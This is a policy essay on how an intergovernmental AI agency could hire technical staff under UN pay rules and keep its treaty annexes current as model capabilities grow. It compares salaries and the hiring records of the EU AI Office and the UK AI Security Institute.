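# Staffing an intergovernmental AI agency and keeping its technical rules current

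## What such an agency would do and why staff and speed matter

Since 2023 researchers, political leaders and heads of AI companies have called for an intergovernmental agency for artificial intelligence (AI). States would create this permanent organisation by treaty, and its own staff would set rules for the most capable AI systems and check that developers follow them. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which both promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, have both pointed to it. The success of an AI counterpart would depend largely on hiring, borrowing and keeping people who understand the leading models about as well as the companies that build them (the frontier labs), and on changing its technical rules about as fast as those models change.

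### How states build an agency

A treaty establishes an agency of this kind and sets out its purpose, its powers and its members' obligations to it. Member states make the agency's decisions in a governing body, which may be an assembly of all members, a smaller council or board, or both, as at the IAEA. The secretariat, made up of the agency's employees, does the daily work. Its staff answer to the agency's head, not to their home governments. Technical annexes, separate from the treaty's main text, often contain the detailed rules, lists and numbers.

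The separation matters because treaty text is slow to change. After signing a treaty, a government usually isn't committed until it ratifies the treaty, that is, gives its formal consent, and in many countries parliament has to vote first. The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it. An amendment normally goes through the same steps in each country, often with no deadline. A legislature facing an election or satisfied with the old text has little reason to hurry, and a minority of slow states can hold up a change that every delegation voted for.

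Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China, which had proposed the organisation and hosts it, was the first to ratify, almost four months later, as reported in EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Older bodies can go decades without new treaty text. The current version of the convention governing the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright, dates from 1979, according to a governance briefing by WIPO (2025). That may mean only that its members are content, but a rule that specifies an amount of computing power would need updating sooner.

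Treaties usually put technical rules that need regular updating in annexes. The main text of an AI treaty might require each state to report any training run above "the threshold in Annex A", and the annex would give the number. Governments ratify the obligation once, and the governing body can then revise the number through a simpler procedure set out in the treaty. The drawback is that states accept in advance rules that their parliaments have not seen.

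Moving detail out of the treaty does not guarantee speed, though. The IAEA's model inspection agreement was a standard text that needed no change to the agency's founding statute, but it came only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency began. States still had to agree on what inspectors could see.

### The jobs in Belfield's proposal

The date of that inspection agreement comes from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which also contains one of the fuller designs for an AI agency. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, gives the proposed International AI Agency three tasks copied from the IAEA: to develop safeguard standards, to monitor and inspect, and to promote research and share the benefits. It would grow in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test new models and then pool their methods. Summits of governments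 would turn the shared methods into safeguards, and the agency would start to monitor compliance. Trial inspections of data centres would come last. Other plans are stricter. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, would forbid the largest training runs.

Belfield's agency would examine companies and their facilities directly. A rival design by Robert Trager and colleagues, the International AI Organisation, would certify whole jurisdictions and leave the companies to national regulators. An agency that examines firms needs its own engineers, while one that certifies regulators can employ fewer, as long as the regulators have them.

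Four technical jobs follow from Belfield's plan, and they call for different people.

Writing standards means deciding what a developer must do before and during a training run. The standards cover safety cases, which are structured arguments that a run is acceptably safe, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. For protecting weights, Belfield uses a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND and notes that in 2024 no company had reached the third step, at which defences would probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The drafters need experience of training large models and of defending networks. Someone who has never run a large training job will struggle to tell a requirement that takes a developer an afternoon to meet from one that takes a month.

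Staff evaluate a model by testing whether it can, for example, help a novice build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Belfield wants such tests during and after training, with structured access to the model and perhaps to its weights. Testing requires machine-learning engineers who can draw out everything a model can do, since a model tested with poor prompts or missing tools looks weaker than it is. It also requires biologists and security specialists who can judge whether an answer would really help an attacker.

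Inspectors would first check data centres remotely. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not reply in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing. Inspectors would later visit sites to check a random sample of chips or racks for tampering. Hardware engineers and cryptographers would do most of this work, under confidentiality rules that companies can trust. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared they would expose its trade secrets.

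The remaining job is to set thresholds. A compute threshold is the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which rules apply to a model. Belfield uses 10^26 FLOP and expects the figure to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems. Regulators use computation because they can know it before training starts, whereas a model's dangerous abilities may show only afterwards. But computation is only a proxy for danger, and Belfield concedes that large gains in algorithmic efficiency would weaken the whole scheme. The secretariat would therefore need statisticians who know current training methods well to track how much capability a given amount of computation produces.

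All four jobs produce technical findings, which are most of what such an agency has to offer. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the IAEA inspects, assesses the evidence and reports, but leaves it to the UN Security Council or individual governments to decide what to do about a state that breaks the rules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons works in much the same way. It can order an inspection at 12 hours' notice and suspend a member's privileges. It suspended Syria's in 2021, but Russia blocked harsher measures in the Security Council. Better staff would not have changed Russia's vote, but weak staff would make governments less likely to believe an agency's findings.

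In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage says such an agency needs two things, access and credibility, and that credibility includes both real expertise and a visible lack of bias. Brundage thinks the ten largest data centres would be fairly easy to track and the hundred largest much harder. It would be harder still to find out whether a company had quietly switched off a safety feature because it slowed down research, which an inspector who can count chips may still be unable to detect.

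### What exists in December 2026

No agency of this kind exists. WAICO comes closest in form, as an intergovernmental organisation with a treaty and headquarters in Shanghai. It had 38 founding members by November. According to EconoTimes, it will concentrate on practical partnerships and on building capacity in the Global South, which is very different work from testing frontier models. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists signatories including Russia, Brazil and Serbia, with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, but not the United States, home to most of the frontier labs.

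Other bodies each do a piece of the work:

- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and released a preliminary report in July 2026.
- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presented that report, gives governments a place to talk; Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, describe its first meeting in Geneva.
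- The Council of Europe has a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the EU's executive proposed to join in the European Commission's *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).
- The EU AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under EU law.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government, and belongs to an international network of similar institutes.

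In late November 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

### How fast the systems change

AI models improve a lot in a year by the most commonly used measure of AI progress, the "time horizon". METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates this as the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

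The estimate takes a few steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A horizon of 27 hours is thus no promise of reliable work at that length. If β were 1, the same model would reach 80% success only on tasks of under seven hours.

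The human times are the most uncertain part of the data. For the version of the test used in January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). A blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried that uncertainty through the calculation and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring about the pace, but one possible bias remains untested, which is that METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) separately reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that increasing the time horizon by the same multiple is not always equally difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much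 easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The tasks leave out some kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that extrapolated horizons at 80% success were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

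These objections are reasons not to read the horizon as a description of ordinary office work, but they are a weaker defence of updating rules slowly. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. Even at METR's earlier estimate for 2019 to 2025, a doubling about every seven months, it grows about elevenfold in two years. If an annex agreed in March 2025 had required labs to report any model that could manage an hour-long software task, it would have covered only frontier models at first. By November 2026, it would probably also have covered models well behind the frontier.

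### Two tests

A design for the agency can be held against two tests.

**Can the staff check a developer's claims without relying on the developer?** A lab might state that its new model gives no real help to someone building a weapon. An agency that only reads the lab's report and finds it well argued has checked very little. Its staff must be able to choose their own tests, run them properly and notice when a result looks wrong. They will always need the developer for some things, above all access to the model, but they must make their own judgements. Brundage hopes that AI auditors could eventually do some of this work, but says that nobody yet knows for which risks that would be feasible.

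One test of such an agency is whether it can change a rule before the systems the rule covers are obsolete. The time that counts runs from when the secretariat sees that a rule no longer fits to when the new version binds the states that host frontier labs. Belfield assumed in 2024 that a new generation of models would arrive every one to two years. On METR's current figures, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles more than three times during a one-year procedure, and a two-year procedure is too slow even at the older, slower rate. Speed matters most for the numbers and test methods that give the treaty's provisions their content, because these go out of date within months. The provisions themselves, such as a duty to report training runs or a right to enter a data centre, can stand for decades.

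## Setting salaries under United Nations pay rules

People who can check a frontier lab's claims could usually work for the lab instead, so the agency has to make them a decent offer, but it may not be free to set the terms. Most UN agencies, including the IAEA, belong to the UN common system, which has shared rules on pay and employment. An AI agency built on the same model would probably join too, which would put its engineers on the same salary scale as the UN's lawyers, economists and aid coordinators. Governments closely watch the total cost of the system. It covers about 131,000 staff in roughly 30 organisations and cost $15.8 billion in 2024, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *A UN Civil Service Worth Paying For* (2026).

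### From grade to take-home pay

The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), a 15-member body appointed by the UN General Assembly, recommends the salary scale, and the Assembly approves it. ICSC's *United Nations Common System of Salaries, Allowances and Benefits* (2022) describes how salaries are set.

The organisation scores each job on a common points system, and the score determines the grade. Professional grades run from P-1 to P-5, followed by two director grades, D-1 and D-2, and then assistant secretaries-general and under-secretaries-general. An experienced specialist is typically a P-4 and a team leader a P-5, while a D-2 usually runs a large division. Within a grade, staff with satisfactory service move up one pay step every year until step VII and every two years after that. A P-4 takes 18 years to move from step I to step XIII, and base salary rises by 26% over that time.

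The net base salary is the same all over the world. ICSC adds a post adjustment for the cost of living in each city, which it measures against New York every four or five years and updates for inflation and exchange rates in between. Each point of a city's multiplier adds 1% of base salary:

net pay = net base salary × (1 + multiplier / 100)

The table applies this to three grades at step VI. The base salaries come from ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* (2026). The February 2026 multipliers are 56.3 for Vienna, 75.6 for New York and 93.8 for Geneva, from Pagan's *Impact of the review of the Post Adjustment of New York* (2026).

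| Grade, step VI | Net base salary | Net pay in Vienna | Net pay in New York | Net pay in Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-4 | $95,384 | $149,085 | $167,494 | $184,854 |
| P-5 | $112,861 | $176,402 | $198,184 | $218,725 |
| D-2 | $143,460 | $224,228 | $251,916 | $278,025 |

Most of the extra pay that UN staff receive in Geneva covers the city's higher prices, so basing the agency in an expensive city would do little to make its job offers more attractive.

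These are take-home figures, because most member states exempt UN salaries from income tax and the organisation refunds the tax that a few charge their own nationals. Someone with a dependent spouse gets another 6%, which brings the P-4 in Vienna to about $158,000. Staff can also get a grant towards their children's education, and newcomers can get a rent subsidy. In headquarters cities the subsidy starts at 80% of the rent above a set share of the person's pay, begins to shrink after four years and stops after seven.

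Base salaries on the published scale rose by 1.6% in January 2026, but take-home pay did not change because ICSC cut the post adjustment multipliers to match. New York's multiplier fell from 75.5 to 72.7 (Pagan, 2026, *Post adjustment classification memo for January 2026*). Real increases come through the post adjustment, and American civil service pay limits how high it can rise.

### The American benchmark

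UN professional pay follows the Noblemaire principle, named after the chairman of a League of Nations committee. The principle is that an international civil service should be able to recruit from every member state, including the one with the highest salaries. The UN therefore sets professional pay by reference to the best-paid national civil service, which has always been the US federal service.

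ICSC compares UN net pay in New York with US federal net pay for equivalent jobs in Washington, after allowing for the difference in living costs. The result is called the margin, and a margin of 117 means that UN staff get 17% more. The Assembly wants it between 110 and 120, ideally at 115, and ICSC steps in if it goes below 113 or above 117. The premium is meant to attract people to a job abroad with little security and few promotions. Some commissioners doubt that it should be so large, since allowances already pay for living abroad. They think a margin of 101 would satisfy the principle.

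The upper limit now holds pay down. In February 2026, New York's living costs justified a pay index of 179.3, but ICSC set it at 175.6 to keep the margin at 117. It then reduced the indices of all other cities in proportion. Vienna's multiplier was set at 56.3 instead of 59.6, which lowers the pay of the P-4 in the table by about $3,100 a year.

ICSC checks from time to time whether another country's civil service has overtaken that of the United States as the best paid. The *Report of the International Civil Service Commission for 2025* (2025) covers the latest check, which compared cash pay adjusted for living costs and exchange rates. Austria's civil service paid 25.6% less than the American one, France's 28.0% less, Germany's 30.0% less and the Netherlands' 36.4% less. ICSC decided that benefits could not close gaps of that size and kept the American benchmark.

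Staff representatives objected that the study had left out Switzerland and Singapore, which may well pay more. ICSC concluded that neither country could qualify under its method, which requires a civil service that is large enough, has comparable grades and supplies regular data. The "highest-paid" service is therefore the highest-paid among those that meet these requirements.

Adding Switzerland would probably help an AI agency a little, but it wouldn't solve the larger problem, which is that the formula leaves out company pay. A government salary is a sensible benchmark for lawyers and economists, who may well go to a national government if they turn down the UN. For machine-learning engineers, however, the agency's main rivals are companies. The principle is meant to let the UN recruit even where pay is highest, but it fails to do that for these engineers, whom the agency needs most.

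### What a lab would have to pay

A lab usually offers a taxable salary and shares in the company. The salary can be compared with UN pay using two sets of ICSC figures.

Many frontier lab jobs are in San Francisco, where ICSC's multiplier is 79.7. A P-4 there would take home $171,405, which by ICSC's measure buys about what $149,085 buys in Vienna. The equivalent taxed salary can be calculated from ICSC's rates for staff assessment, a notional income tax. The rates are 17% on the first $50,000, 24% on the next $50,000, 30% on the next $50,000 and 34% on everything above. The first $150,000 of salary therefore leaves $114,500. The remaining $56,905 is 66% of another $86,220, so the taxed equivalent is about $236,000.

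The same calculation gives about $284,000 for a P-5, $367,000 for a D-2 and $449,000 for an under-secretary-general, the highest rank on the scale. These are rough break-even points, because actual taxes depend on location and family circumstances, and benefits such as the education grant would raise the figures for parents.

UN pay is better than its base scale suggests. A graduate engineer or a university researcher could move to Vienna and live well on it. But experienced researchers at the leading American labs commonly earn more than the agency could pay at P-4 and P-5, the grades at which it would hire most of its technical staff. It could match some lab salaries by appointing people as directors, but a secretariat has few director posts, and they go to people who run divisions.

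Shares make the pay gap much wider. At a company whose value is rising fast, they can be worth more than the salary, and an intergovernmental agency has nothing similar to offer. A recruit from an AI lab who kept their shares would be inspecting a company they partly owned, so joining the agency may mean giving up past earnings as well as future ones.

### The proposed pay freeze

UN pay is more likely to fall behind in the next few years than to catch up. In December 2025 the General Assembly kept the current margin but asked the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) for options with a different range and a lower midpoint, according to *Resolution from the UNGA on the Common System* (2026) by FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations.

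ICSC finished a review of the whole pay package in July 2026. It recommended changes to family and education support, mobility, rent subsidies and pay during telework, which would start in July 2027 (ICSC, 2026). It asked for more time on the margin, proposing to report in 2028 and to hold net pay in New York at its current level until 31 December of that year. The Assembly, which makes the final decision, took up the package in the autumn.

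From 2015 to 2025, net pay in New York rose by an average of 2.3% a year, and federal salaries in Washington by 2.7%. If a freeze removed two annual increases of the usual size, by 2028 the P-4 in New York would earn about $7,800 a year less than without it. The margin would fall from 117 to about 111, or to about 113 if federal pay rose by only 1.7% a year, as its base scale did in 2025. The freeze could therefore push the margin below its present midpoint before ICSC had reported on whether that was wise. It would also affect pay in other cities, because New York is the base for all the multipliers.

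FICSA opposes any cut. Its *UN Pay and Benefits Review Reaches Next Stage* (2026) cites an ICSC paper that compared full packages, including benefits, and found the American one more generous at 21 of 25 duty stations. FICSA is an interested party, but the finding is ICSC's own. It is compatible with a margin of 117, because that figure covers only cash pay in two American cities. FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026) puts the savings from job cuts across the UN system in 2025 at more than $1 billion, so a new agency would be asking for higher salaries while older ones were cutting staff.

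### Ways round the scale

The simplest way is to pay a premium for scarce skills. The common system has been able to do this since 2015, when the Assembly approved a recruitment incentive for experts in "highly specialized fields" whom an organisation could not otherwise attract. Few organisations have used it. ICSC (2022) found that two had made payments since its previous review. WIPO, the patent and copyright agency, had paid a software specialist in Geneva $17,500 over two years, and the children's agency UNICEF had paid a partnerships officer in Washington $15,000. The earlier review had found one other organisation, the UN Development Programme. WIPO's payment would add about 5% a year to what a P-4 in Geneva earns today, which is unlikely to sway a candidate with an offer from an AI lab.

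The low take-up has several possible causes. Nobody had defined the specialised fields, and many organisations would have had to change their own staff rules first. UN personnel managers argued that a tool meant for rare cases should rarely be used. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, was more worried, reporting that more candidates were declining its offers and more staff were leaving, above all in information technology. It asked for a way to get scarce skills approved before it approached a candidate.

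Staff federations saw a risk of favouritism. One warned that candidates would use the incentive to bargain, and that men tend to do better at this. Another feared that richer organisations would outbid poorer ones. A commissioner pointed out that both recipients came from developed countries. That last objection would be hard for an AI agency to answer, since many of the people it would want to pay extra already work in a few rich countries. The agency could address some of the others by publishing a short list of occupations, such as model evaluation and chip security, and paying everyone in them the same premium.

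One of the federations proposed changing job descriptions and grades instead. Grading an engineer's post P-5 rather than P-4 adds about $27,000 a year in Vienna and needs no new rule. The points system limits this, because the duties have to justify the grade. If an agency overstated every engineer's duties to justify the higher grade, its engineers would be team leaders in name only.

Consultants are outside the salary scale, so the agency could pay them closer to a market rate. Hiring them makes sense for a bounded piece of work, such as a review of one test method, but suits the core jobs poorly. A consultant who leaves after six months takes with them what they learned about a lab's systems, and may go on to work for that lab. States may also be slower to accept an inspection report by someone who is not on the agency's staff.

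The remaining option is to stay out of the common system. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) do so although both are UN specialised agencies, and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, also sets its own pay. In ICSC's 2025 comparison, net pay was 30.2% higher at the World Bank than at the UN, and 26.0% higher at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries. In 2020 the gaps were 36.6% and 28.2%. *Are UN staff actually overpaid?*, a post on the blog casquebleu, puts IMF pay above the UN's too.

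If the World Bank's average pay advantage over the UN applied to a P-4, the break-even salary in San Francisco would rise from about $236,000 to $315,000. The agency could then match more lab salaries, but still not the shares that labs offer. The increase would cost around $10 million a year for 200 engineers, which is small compared with the UN's pay bill.

Several commissioners thought the comparison unfair, because the World Bank earns income from its work while UN agencies depend on contributions from their members. An AI agency would probably depend on contributions too, and the contributing governments would include many that want the UN margin lowered. Outside the common rules, the agency would also lose some of the benefits they provide, since they keep agencies from bidding against each other and let staff move easily between them. Those are good reasons for an ordinary agency to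 join, but they matter less for one whose specialists would mostly come from companies and universities and return there. The founders would do better to decide whether to join before the agency hires anyone, because switching pay systems later means renegotiating everyone's terms.

### How much pay matters

Many people at the UN doubt that money is what draws staff. In a 2023 survey cited by the Center on International Cooperation, professional staff ranked pay third among their reasons for joining, second among reasons for staying and sixth among reasons for leaving. One staff federation told the ICSC it found it hard to believe that a job in Geneva, advertised worldwide, could attract no willing candidates.

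The survey is weak evidence for an AI agency to rely on, because it reached only people who had taken the job. It missed those who had seen the salary and not applied, or had turned down an offer. ICSC itself noted that it had no actual data on how well the system attracts and keeps people. ICAO's declined offers are evidence against the survey's result, and they were in the occupation closest to the one an AI agency would hire for. ICAO's representative also replied to the federation that people would always be available but might not be good enough.

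AI researchers want things besides money, and the agency could offer some of them. Its staff might see unreleased models from several rival companies, which nobody at a single lab can do, and their findings could affect what governments allow. But researchers who want to train large models need enormous computing power, and the labs have far more of it than an inspectorate is likely to get. The agency's most likely recruits are therefore people who would rather test systems than build them and who can afford the lower pay.

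In the survey, pay mattered more to UN staff in deciding whether to stay than in deciding whether to join, so keeping engineers may be a bigger worry than recruiting them. An engineer might come to Vienna for the mission and accept the salary for two years. By the fourth year, after a freeze and with the rent subsidy about to shrink, the same engineer would know a great deal about how several labs test their models, and would be worth more to any of those labs than when the agency hired them.

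## What public AI offices have managed to hire

Some public bodies already compete with frontier labs for staff, and their results are the closest evidence on whether an international agency could do the same. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, opened in 2024 and enforces the EU AI Act. The UK AI Security Institute was founded in 2023 and has no enforcement role. Their US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The UK institute has hired far more technical staff than the EU office, although even an engineer at the top of its advertised pay scale takes home less than a mid-level UN specialist.

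### The EU AI Office

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the EU's AI office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office took about two years to reach that number. After one year it had a little over 100 people, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 before the end of the year, which would have made 160. In July 2026 it had 145, according to a Commission official cited in Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

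Only about half of the AI Office's staff supervise AI companies. The regulation and compliance unit had 34 people, and the AI safety unit, which evaluates the most capable models, had 38. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a figure of 36 for what appears to be the same safety unit, a few days before the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine model providers on 2 August. Earlier in the year, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had put it at over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late September the New York Times counted about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). These differences are small and could come from how each source counted, but the unit clearly did not grow much in the months when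 its workload increased most.

Another 38 posts were proposed for the office, but Soares makes clear that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, implied an earlier start by describing the office as expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring companies. These are probably the same jobs as in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants that estimates about 40 contract posts over the course of 2027. The 38 would add to the existing staff, and none of them was at work when enforcement began. Not all of them would be engineers, because the call also seeks lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals.

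If the Commission filled all 38 posts and nobody left, the two units would have 110 people, fewer than outside experts want. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders, attributes the same target to an open letter from eight think tanks. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already asked for 200 people in the two units. These higher numbers come from people who want strict enforcement, but the office has also fallen short of its own plans.

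Part of the shortfall is in posts that the EU budget does not cover. The rest is a recruitment problem, which Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described in autumn 2025. Advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax on them. Applicants had to be EU citizens, and the office was under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. The European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a vacancy notice from the following summer, refers to a list of underrepresented member states. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that few Europeans have the right skills. Those who do often move to the United States or prefer European cities with a larger AI industry, such as London or Paris.

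Hiring also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Uuk gave no numbers, but the 2026 call makes this plausible. Candidates had to register in the EU's central recruitment database and send the AI Office a separate form by 8 September 2026. When a post opens, the Commission searches the forms for the best matches and may invite them to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test does not guarantee a job, so an engineer with another offer would have to turn it down for only a chance at a post. Because the posts would open throughout 2027, a successful applicant might start anywhere between four and fifteen months after the deadline, on an initial one-year contract.

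The senior posts took longest to fill. The Brussels think tank CFG complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the office had neither a head for its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it was set up. Both posts were still empty in autumn 2025. Applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). In those twenty months, the length of tasks that AI models could complete doubled almost three times, even at the slower of METR's two rates.

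The office has still attracted some strong people. The safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and RAND, and others came from Google and the British institute. The Commission also recruited 27 technology specialists in two hiring rounds in 2024. People with the right background will work for an office like this, but the office has had trouble hiring enough of them and filling its senior posts.

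### The UK institute and the US center

In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had about 250 staff. About 90 of them were technical, more than twice the total staff of the EU safety unit. Its early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. CFG calculated that within three months of its founding, the institute had hired people with over 50 years of combined experience at frontier labs. The institute started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the EU office.

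The institute pays its engineers outside the British government's standard pay framework for digital staff, adding a technical allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for its cyber and autonomous systems team that was online in November 2026, lists the amounts. At the lowest level, the base salary is £40,850 and the allowance is £24,150 to £34,150. At the highest, the base is £76,475 and the allowance is £68,525, for a total of £145,000. Depending on the level, the allowance is between 59% and 96% of the base.

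With an allowance for scarce skills, an agency can pay engineers much more without classifying them as managers or raising the salaries of lawyers and administrators. An agency under UN rules could learn from this, since the UN's own incentive for scarce skills is far smaller and rarely used.

The British salaries are less generous than they look, because staff pay full income tax on them. At current rates, £145,000 leaves about £88,600 after income tax and national insurance, or roughly $120,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used. A P-4 in Vienna takes home about $149,000, and Vienna is cheaper than London. The comparison leaves out one advantage of the British institute, which is that its recruits can often stay in a city where they already live and their partners have jobs. Still, it suggests that the UN pay scale alone would not stop an agency from hiring engineers like those the institute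 has hired.

Other terms of employment also help. The institute tells applicants that it may be able to take people of any nationality if they pass a criminal record check and basic security vetting. It offers them plenty of computing power and access to several labs' models before release. Ian Hogarth, its chair, described it to Transformer as a startup within government, free of much of the usual bureaucracy.

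The American center made one very prominent early appointment, hiring Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety. CFG noted that this took about as little time as the British institute had needed to find its first experts. The center belongs to the US federal civil service, whose pay is the benchmark for UN salaries, so its success in filling ordinary engineering posts would be a good test of whether UN pay can attract engineers. Christiano's appointment is weaker evidence, because someone like him has many options and presumably did not take a government job for the salary.

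### What might explain the difference

The table sets out the two European cases, where the contrast is clearest.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 145 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Technical capacity | 38 in the safety unit, most of them technical | About 90 technical staff |
| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at the start |
| Advertised pay | $55,000–120,000, with little tax (2025) | £65,000–145,000, fully taxed (2026) |
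| Eligible nationalities | EU citizens only | Potentially any |
| Hiring procedure | Central database and tests, taking months | Free of much civil service procedure |
| Role | Enforces a law and can fine companies | Tests and researches models |

Pay probably explains less of the gap than the advertised ranges suggest. After tax, the top of the British range is about equal to the top of the EU's. This comparison is rough because the ranges are a year apart and cover different mixes of jobs. The British institute's real advantage may be that it can pay extra for the skills it lacks, which the EU's pay scales leave little room to do.

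Legal power alone does not seem to attract many recruits. The British institute has hired more engineers than the EU office, though only the EU office can demand access to models and fine their developers. Uuk told Transformer that many of the institute's staff may work entirely on advanced models, outside any regulatory regime, and that it was hard to understand why the EU office was much less ambitious. An international agency would probably combine the two jobs. Its evaluators would do much the same work as the British institute's, but would also have to write findings that stand up to challenge from a government or a company.

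There is more direct evidence that nationality rules and slow hiring limit recruitment. The citizenship rule excludes most of the world's AI specialists, and the EU office has lost willing candidates to delays. A global agency could recruit more widely than the EU does, at least if the countries with the most specialists joined. Hiring faster would be harder, because the agency would face many of the constraints that slow hiring in Brussels, including budgets that member states must approve and concern for national balance.

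Three offices are too few to show how much each factor matters. The British institute had more money, more freedom to set pay, wider eligibility and quicker procedures, and it is in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters. Because it had all these advantages at once, nobody can tell which of them made the difference or whether any would have worked alone. Staff numbers also depend on how much a government is willing to fund. An office with 40 well-chosen engineers and no vacancies may be better staffed than one with 90 engineers and a hundred vacancies. Headcounts also don't show whether the staff can check a lab's claims without relying on the lab, which is what an agency would most need to know.

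The British institute's freedoms may also be hard to copy. A single government created the institute and could exempt it from government rules. An intergovernmental agency would need its member states to agree to similar exemptions, including states whose citizens would rarely get the highly paid posts.

### Signs that recruitment is failing

An agency's founders could spot problems well before an inspection went wrong if they tracked the right things from the first vacancy.

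Long vacancies are easiest to spot in the top posts. Without a head or a chief scientist, a technical unit has nobody with the standing to judge candidates or persuade former colleagues to apply, so one vacancy can slow hiring for all the other posts. An agency could set a limit of, say, six months for filling these top posts, then reconsider the pay, location or eligibility rules, since readvertising on the same terms would probably bring the same result.

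An agency can learn more from which candidates withdraw than from how many apply, since a well-known agency will always get plenty of applications. When Italy's data protection authority tried to hire four AI experts after its temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, a dozen candidates withdrew over pay and other issues, according to Reuters' *Italian watchdog's AI staff struggle spotlights global challenge*. The intergovernmental agency should record how long each stage of hiring takes, who withdraws and why. If most candidates leave after seeing the salary, the agency has a pay problem, but higher pay may not help much if they leave in the fourth month of waiting.

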